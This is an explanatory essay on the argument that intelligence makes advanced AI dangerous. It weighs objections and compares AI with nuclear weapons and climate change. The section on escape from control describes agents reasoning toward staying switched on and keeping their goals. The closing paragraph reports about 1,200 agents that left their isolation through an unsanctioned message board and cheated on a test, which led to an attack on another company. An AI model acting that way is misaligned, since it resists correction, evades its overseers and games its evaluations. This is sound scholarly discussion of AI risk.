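# The argument that intelligence itself is dangerous, and the comparison of advanced AI with nuclear weapons and climate change

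## What is the argument that intelligence itself is dangerous?

Many researchers, philosophers and company executives think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, for several different reasons. The broadest argument involves no particular machine or chain of events. Its defenders argue that intelligence has given humans power over the world, that great power can do great harm, and that AI may soon bring far more intelligence into the world than has ever existed. They often compare AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, two dangers that people created, and argue that people can start preparing for dangerous AI without knowing when it will arrive.

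Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of task, and a system can have it without being conscious. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against resistance. These definitions are so similar that "intelligence brings power" can look true by definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) avoids this by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and expressly excluding "achieving objectives" from its meaning. Under the broader definition, the claim is still more than a matter of definition if the tasks are problems someone sets, with the means to solve them available, because bringing about outcomes in the world also takes money, materials, allies and time, and other people may try to prevent them.

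*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that few versions of the argument that AI systems will seek power discuss what power is at any length. One leading formal account defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could want that ability out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity, so having power, seeking it and using it badly are three different things.

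A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risks are the most extreme kind, in which humanity goes extinct or its prospects are permanently ruined. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) reports that scholars agree that extinction belongs in this category but disagree about what else does. Some include the collapse of civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, and it might fall well short of superintelligence.

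### The steps of the argument

1. Intelligence is a source of power.
2. Great power can cause catastrophe, by intention, through rivalry or by accident.
3. AI may greatly increase the amount of intelligence at work in the world.
4. Nothing guarantees that safeguards will keep pace with that increase.
5. Therefore the risk of catastrophe from AI deserves serious effort now.

It is easy to accept that intelligence has been a source of power in the past. Carlsmith points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as works that no other species could have produced. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, notes that people keep lions in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster. Other writers prefer to compare people with apes. The argument also requires that additional intelligence keep yielding additional power above the human level. AI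 Impacts, a project that catalogues arguments about AI risk, lists the objection that power takes many forms and that greater competence may not beat all the others in the end. The argument's first step, that intelligence is a source of power, survives this objection in a weak form, because intelligence need not be the only source of power or the strongest.

For the second step, Vold and Harris distinguish between misuse, structural risk and accidents. Misuse is deliberate harm. Structural risk arises when a technology makes disaster more likely by changing the political or military environment, as an arms race might. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended. The argument requires only one of these to be possible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how AI could enable misuse by helping people create new and highly lethal pathogens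 and by giving expert knowledge to many who now lack it.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* records the objection that a related argument, about human values, "applies to anything that empowers humans" and so fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous. Literacy and electricity also made people more powerful, and few people regret them for that. The same objection is sound against this argument's second step. If AI is a special case, it must be because of how much power it adds, how fast, and how well people can control the result.

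The third step is about quantity, and part of the case for it is physical. Carlsmith notes that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, runs on about 20 watts, and has to fit inside a skull. A modern computer can run at two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and a supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse. People can also copy software far more easily than they can educate a child. These figures make it very unlikely that the human brain is the upper limit of intelligence. It is still unclear how much more intelligent a faster or larger system would be, because speed is only one ingredient. Vold and Harris cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall of complexity" as problems grow exponentially harder.

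Superintelligence would satisfy the third step, but so would a very large number of merely competent systems, because they would also add greatly to the intelligence at work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines the danger by AI's effects rather than by comparing its intelligence with ours. It calls AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive wanted to.

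The fourth step is a weak claim because it only denies a guarantee. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts*, set out a stronger version, in which entities much more intelligent than people will end up controlling the future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it, and nobody has yet discovered any. There are two grounds for hope. One is that AI might strengthen defence more than attack. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, an undated blog essay, grants that there is some reason to expect this, but not enough to be confident of it. The other, from Carlsmith, is that people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Using that control to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend is called alignment. Carlsmith says it is a further question whether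 people will have enough control to get the outcomes they want.

The conclusion requires two things that the earlier steps do not provide. The first is a probability. Premises worded with "can", "may" or "nothing guarantees" show only that a catastrophe is possible. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-hundred chance of it means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance means an expected loss of eight. Nearly everyone would think the larger loss worth a great deal of effort to prevent, but the general argument does not settle which chance is nearer the truth. *Simple argument that AI poses danger*, which reasons from the difficulty of steering rapid change, makes no claim about likelihood and treats the bare possibility as enough. That seems inadequate, because a defender of the argument needs at least some reason to think the chance is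 more than negligible, even if no exact figure is available.

The conclusion also requires that effort can do some good. The last of the five steps in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* is that work on the problems is tractable but neglected. Without some such premise, a person could accept that AI is dangerous and reasonably do nothing about it.

Critics often attack claims that the argument does not make. It does not say when a catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith chose to assess the risk up to 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live until then, and he says that his main arguments do not depend on any particular period. The argument also does not assume that machines will hate anyone. The Singularity Institute, an early research organisation in the field, attributed the danger to indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and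 AI systems may have other uses for those resources. The argument does not require machines to be conscious either, and Vold and Harris blame Hollywood for the idea that scholars fear conscious machines deciding to destroy humanity. Finally, the argument concludes only that there is a risk. Carlsmith, who thinks the danger disturbingly large, first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind he studied at about 5 per cent by 2070, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

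### The general argument and particular scenarios

A scenario is a specific course of events in which AI causes catastrophe. In the best-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the world into them. Most scenarios in the literature involve loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct.

Carlsmith's paper uses both kinds of reasoning. He begins with a view close to the general argument, that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". He then makes a narrower argument in six steps about what happens by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that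 would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in these ways and cause enormous damage; (5) their power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The drawback of this detail is that the argument fails if any step is false. Someone who thought each of the six steps 60 per cent likely, given the steps before it, would put the overall probability at just under 5 per cent. Most of this multiplication doesn't apply to the general argument, because it covers many routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. But that breadth also makes it less useful. A government that accepted it would still not know whether to worry most about terrorists, arms races or the machines' goals, and would struggle to say what evidence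 would show the worry to be mistaken.

An objection to one scenario therefore weakens the general argument without refuting it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue their values to a degree that would be existentially catastrophic if they succeeded, and finds that the arguments for it face significant obstacles. If that is right, misuse and rivalry could still lead to catastrophe. But the general argument would be seriously weakened, because *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* identifies misaligned goals as the more prominent concern in the literature. People who worry mostly about misaligned goals would have less reason to worry.

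### From Butler to the 2023 statement

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that people were creating their own successors by giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". He thought it was only a question of time before machines held supremacy over the world. He did not think this would be bad for people, at least materially, because machines would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, and so would treat them as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. Butler nonetheless ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. His letter links intelligence to power but does not argue that this power would lead to catastrophe.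 Its reassurance depends entirely on machines continuing to need people, which Butler admitted might not last.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) argued that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

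The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the third step of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. In the 1965 paper, Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition raises the problem of safeguards, but Good still favored building such a machine, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

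In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument in a newspaper article, which ran in The Independent as *Stephen Hawking*. A notice of 6 May from the University of Cambridge (2014) described it as a call for more research. The four scientists wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They saw this as a reason for fear but also for hope, because machines that magnified human intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They thought the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. They also complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem, and said the world was treating AI more or less as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people were simply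 waiting for them.

Nine years later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. No leader from Meta signed. The statement gives no argument for its conclusion, so its weight comes from its signatories. Their signatures are good evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, but they do not show which argument had persuaded them.

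### Two uses of nuclear weapons and climate change

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons or climate change may be doing either of two things, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion.

*The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* counts nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change as risks that intelligence produced, and infers that much more intelligence will produce more such risks, sooner. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933, five years before fission was discovered, that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. It argues that a surge of intelligent effort might lead to more world-threatening technologies in quick succession. Nuclear weapons and climate change also illustrate different routes to harm, since people built the bomb deliberately and in rivalry with one another, but warmed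 the climate as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

Others use nuclear weapons and climate change as models of how a threat behaves and how governments might deal with it. In its press release, for example, the Center for AI Safety recalls the early debates about atomic energy and observes that countries have cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Someone might likewise cite climate change to show that a danger can build up slowly while its size remains uncertain.

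An objection to nuclear weapons as a model for AI may not apply to their use as evidence that intelligence is dangerous. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would be working against the people who wanted to contain it. This counts against nuclear accidents as a model for AI, but has no bearing on whether the bomb was a product of human intelligence. The evidential use has other weaknesses. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* asks whether nuclear and biological weapons really are products of intelligence "or something else", and war, industry and state power all contributed to them. Vold and Harris add that experts assign a relatively low probability to human extinction from nuclear war. The bomb is therefore strong evidence that intelligence can create catastrophic risks, but much weaker evidence that it can create existential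 ones.

Nuclear weapons and climate change already exist, while a great increase in the world's intelligence is still partly a forecast. Published descriptions of AI also go out of date quickly. *Superintelligence FAQ* stated in 2016 that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. In 2021 Vold and Harris still described AI systems' abilities as limited to particular domains. A later editor's note in the FAQ reports that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model that is already old by late 2026, could write computer programs and scored better than 89 per cent of people on the American entrance exams for college, law school and the legal profession.

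## Does more intelligence bring more power?

The usual evidence that intelligence brings power is a comparison between humans and other apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do to their forests, and few of those people wish gorillas harm. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

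The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that a physically weaker species can end up with nearly all the power. The argument about AI further assumes that humans got their power from intelligence, and that more intelligent machines would gain power over people in the same way. But humans also have language, cooperate in much larger groups and are far more numerous than gorillas, and nobody can tell from a single case which of these differences mattered. The comparison is even less reliable for machines, because they did not evolve and so far run on equipment that people own.

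Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that superior intelligence does not determine which species die out. They know of no species except humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. They also point to the Late Devonian period, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, and many of them were presumably more intelligent than plants.

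An organism can transform the planet without intelligence, as plants did when they changed the atmosphere. But that did not give plants much power, because they could not have aimed for a different atmosphere, or changed course if another species had tried to stop them. People can do both, though often badly.

### Individual cleverness and shared culture

A more serious challenge is that humans owe their power to something in their minds, but not mainly to individual cleverness. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that people can live almost anywhere on Earth because they learn from one another. Each generation inherits tools and techniques, makes small improvements, and passes them on, often without understanding why they work. Eventually a group has knowledge that none of its members could have worked out alone.

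Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller and his men were as intelligent as anyone else, but they all died. Inuit had lived in the same area for centuries because they had inherited ways of hunting, making clothes and building shelters that suited it. The crew could not invent these for themselves in two winters.

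The timing of human success also supports this explanation. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and powered flight little more than a century ago. Human brains did not improve nearly that fast. Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, which Carlsmith cites as works of human intelligence, are at least as much products of accumulated culture, since nobody could build either alone.

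Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, studied how humans and apes differ before schooling has had much effect. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tests included copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated and following another's gaze. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right, and both groups of apes between 33 and 36 per cent.

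If humans were more intelligent in every way, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test, but they were far ahead only in the skills that let people learn from others. The result is limited because the children were very young and the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children most on the social tests. Human adults reason about the physical world much better than chimpanzees do, but they have had years of teaching, so testing them would not separate innate ability from culture.

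If Boyd, Richerson and Henrich are right, a brilliant machine that could not draw on people's knowledge might be almost as helpless as Franklin's crew. That is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a single machine outwits the world by pure reasoning. It weakens the general argument much less, because learning from others is a mental ability, and Carlsmith's loose cluster of abilities includes learning and communicating. The argument's first step can still hold if intelligence is understood in this wider sense, but a high score on reasoning tests would then be a poor guide to how much power a system has.

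The cultural explanation may even make AI look more dangerous. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge people took millennia to accumulate. Developers can then spread any new skill by copying the model. Turing also predicted that machines would sharpen their wits by talking to one another, which is much like culture.

This argument has two limits. First, culture improves when many people try different things and keep what works, but copies of one model tend to have the same knowledge and the same gaps. They can share a discovery almost instantly, but that doesn't make them more likely to make one. Second, people would belong to this culture too. Unlike a gorilla, which can't read an engineering manual, a person can read what an AI system writes and use it. Humans would lose this advantage only if the machines' work became too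 fast or too complicated for them to follow.

### Clever people and uneven machines

The cleverest people do not run the world, though one might expect them to if intelligence brings power. Presidents are rarely the best mathematicians of their generation, and birth, wealth, charm and luck all help people reach high office.

One reply is that humans differ little in ability compared with the gap between humans and gorillas, so other differences decide which humans gain the most power. Similarly, height strongly affects who can play professional basketball but has much less effect on which professionals are best, because nearly all of them are tall. Powerful people can also hire clever ones. A president who knows no physics can command a nuclear arsenal because the intelligence that built it came from an organisation.

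These replies are good, but they concede that a small advantage in intelligence evidently brings little power. An AI system slightly better than the best human adviser might just become another adviser whom people consult and sometimes ignore. For the argument to work, the advantage must be very large or very easy to multiply. AI differs most from a human genius in how easily its advantage can be multiplied, because a genius has one body and a limited working day.

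The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to ranking minds this way. He argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post about *Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's reply. Russell says a machine might exceed people on every relevant dimension, but the argument does not require this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this would be "cold comfort to the chimpanzees".

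Russell is right that one species can dominate another without being better at everything. But his example also supports Kelly, because the chimpanzees' superior memory did not give them power. Some mental abilities bring much more power than others, and the results of Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the most important ones for humans were social. A machine that outperformed people on a few tasks could therefore gain much more power than one that outperformed them on many. Estimating how much power an AI system might acquire requires looking at its particular abilities, which is less convenient than using a single scale but still possible.

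### What thinking cannot do by itself

Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Scientists can't discover how cells age just by thinking about it. They have to grow cells and wait for them to age, which takes just as long for a more intelligent scientist. Even a perfect design for a new machine is useless without the metal and the factory to make it.

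Intelligence can reduce, but not eliminate, the time and resources that experiments require. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, notices patterns in published results, and uses simulations when they are accurate enough. But if an experiment takes a year, even a scientist who picks the right one on the first attempt has to wait a year. The need for experiments is therefore a much stronger objection to predictions of overnight transformation than to the claim that more intelligence eventually brings more power.

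Some outcomes are also very hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because errors grow about a thousandfold in ten doublings. If politics and markets are even partly chaotic, no amount of intelligence will let anyone plan every move years ahead.

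Chaos limits power, but less than it limits prediction, because people rarely need to predict a system perfectly to get what they want from it. Someone who cannot forecast next month's weather can still install heating. Unpredictability also hampers everyone, so an agent that forecasts slightly further ahead than its rivals, or recovers faster from surprises, may still beat them.

Richards and colleagues put more weight on AI's physical dependence on people, who provide its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. AI systems could not maintain themselves without that help, and a superintelligent system would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture all became fully automatic. That would be a long process, and people could intervene at each stage. Richards and colleagues add that robotics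 is advancing much more slowly than AI software.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could turn on humanity tomorrow. Like Samuel Butler's reassurance in 1863, however, it holds only while machines depend on people, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate the work that people now do. The objection also doesn't apply to the people who control AI systems, since a government that used AI to dominate its neighbours would have the mines and power stations it needed.

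### Access and institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for separating intelligence from power. They accept that AI will be important and compare it with electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work inside them.

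Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must go through similar stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use those products and change their habits, rules and laws to suit them. A better model speeds up only the first stage directly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in areas where mistakes can kill, such as medicine.

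Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided humans. Technology has made humans vastly more powerful over the last few thousand years, with little change in their biology, and AI is another technology they can use. An advanced AI system should therefore be compared with a team of trained people who have good tools, including other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such teams to remain competitive with AI in many areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think safety depends more on limiting what people allow AI to control than on limiting how capable it is.

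Institutions do limit how much power a capable system gets. A system that could run a hospital perfectly has no power over the hospital until somebody gives it access to the records and the budget. But the people who decide how much access to give are under pressure, which weakens the argument. If a system does useful work, its owner will want it to do more, and a company that insists on checking every action may lose business to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unreliable systems are bad for business too. This is true when customers notice failures quickly, but it is less reassuring about systems that perform well for years before anything goes wrong.

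Institutions also slow some users more than others. A hospital needs regulators, insurers and doctors to agree before it changes how it works, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it appears. If AI gives both the same new ability, the less scrupulous one may well turn it into power first.

### Evidence from persuasion, hacking and biology

Persuasion could link AI's abilities to real power, because a system that could persuade people would not need hands or factories of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers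 measured each persuader's effect against a control group who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversations. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four former world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight hours on paid research. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was still less than the AI's, and the improvement was small enough to be chance.

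The advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

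The experiments show that a machine with roughly human skill can gain an advantage over the best humans just by working faster. They do not show that AI understands people better than a champion debater does. The advantage from speed is enough for the first step of the argument if intelligence includes how fast a system can produce and use knowledge.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but it does not refute it, because giving away part of a small windfall goes only very mildly against one's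 own interests.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation about policy, which most voters would not do for a stranger. One conversation with a persuasive AI evidently has little lasting influence. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether many conversations would have more.

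AI models' scores on computer security tests have risen very quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take people 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

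Those networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI then built harder ones. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest so far, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

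These scores do not measure the chance of breaking into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

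Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which have interrupted services or compromised systems. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did only what ordinary criminals could already do, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, though the government has not identified the tools and the investigation is unfinished. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals. As with persuasion, much of the added power seems to come from doing familiar things on a much larger scale.

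The evidence so far is much weaker for laboratory biology, which, unlike persuasion by text and attacks on networks, does not take place entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time, with their biology safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill with medical as well as harmful uses.

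The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The models had done well on written biology tests, but they often gave the novices wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The novices may also have been unable to recognise bad answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

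The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, although this difference too fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

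The lack of a significant gain does not show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have had to find and pay for. The trial is good evidence that models with impressive scores on biology tests did not turn untrained people into competent biologists in 2025, but it does not show how much an experienced biologist would have gained.

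## Why would more power be dangerous?

Greater power can lead to catastrophe in three ways. People may misuse it, rivals may take reckless risks as they compete for it, and AI systems may escape human control and use it themselves. These dangers can combine, since a company rushing to beat its rivals is more likely to release a system that it cannot control or that criminals can exploit.

### Misuse and rivalry

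Very few people want to kill on an enormous scale, and most of those who do lack the ability. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is one in a million. If 10,000 specialists have the necessary skill, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them would do it. If AI gives the same ability to a billion people, about a thousand of them would. This calculation assumes that specialists are as likely as anyone else to commit mass destruction, and those who try may still fail. But it shows how a technology could become far more dangerous without making anyone more malicious.

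The physicist Michael Nielsen fears that AI will greatly increase the competence of groups that want to cause mass destruction. His example in *ASI existential risk* (2025) is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, a tiny fraction of what they intended. However, the biology trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 greatly increased the competence of novices.

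People who are not fanatics can also misuse power. Nielsen points out that a great many people want power over others, and that colonial governments often destroyed whole peoples for being in the way. A government with a large lead in AI might treat its neighbours or its own citizens similarly, and its leaders could still consider themselves reasonable.

Rivalry can cause a disaster that nobody wants. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, so they might have gone ahead. An AI company that wants to test a system for another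 year faces a similar problem if it expects a competitor to release one first.

The rivals can also be ordinary people, each doing a negligible amount of harm. Bostrom imagines an action that would save each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. This is only a guess, but climate change shows that people will accept a private benefit when most of the harm falls on others.

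### Escape from control

Two ideas explain why an AI system might cause a catastrophe even though nobody asked it to. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. The other is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention in *AI Safety* that Bostrom introduced both terms in a 2012 paper.

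Suppose a company gives an AI agent the goal of solving as many mathematical problems as possible. The agent could solve more problems with more computers, which it could get with money or with help from people who own them. It will solve no more problems if someone switches it off, and probably fewer if someone gives it a different goal. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources, stay switched on and keep its goal, even though it doesn't fear death or dislike people. The same reasoning applies if its goal is to cure diseases or sell shoes.

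Resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, but a system won't necessarily pursue them regardless of the consequences. An agent that has to answer one question and then stop gains little from surviving. Taking resources from people also requires effort and provokes resistance, so it would be a poor plan for most small tasks. Developers can train systems to accept being switched off, but they then have to find out whether the training worked. The danger is greatest when a system has an open-ended goal, works for a long time without supervision and is capable enough to expect to win a conflict.

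According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be good. Intelligence helps a system achieve its goals, so if those goals are bad, greater intelligence lets it do more harm. Such a system might learn exactly what people value and why without caring about those values, just as a confidence trickster may understand what his victims want and use that knowledge to rob them.

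The thesis is only that ability does not ensure good aims, not that bad aims are likely. Developers do not pick a system's goals at random, and a model that learns from human writing might acquire some human values along with human knowledge. Experiments are needed to determine how often and how firmly models acquire those values.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attempts to cheat on a test during the same episode led to an attack on another company. This did not require hostility to that company, because a goal as ordinary as a good test score was enough. But people regained control, so the episode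 is much better evidence that AI systems can adopt harmful means than that they can keep power once they have it.

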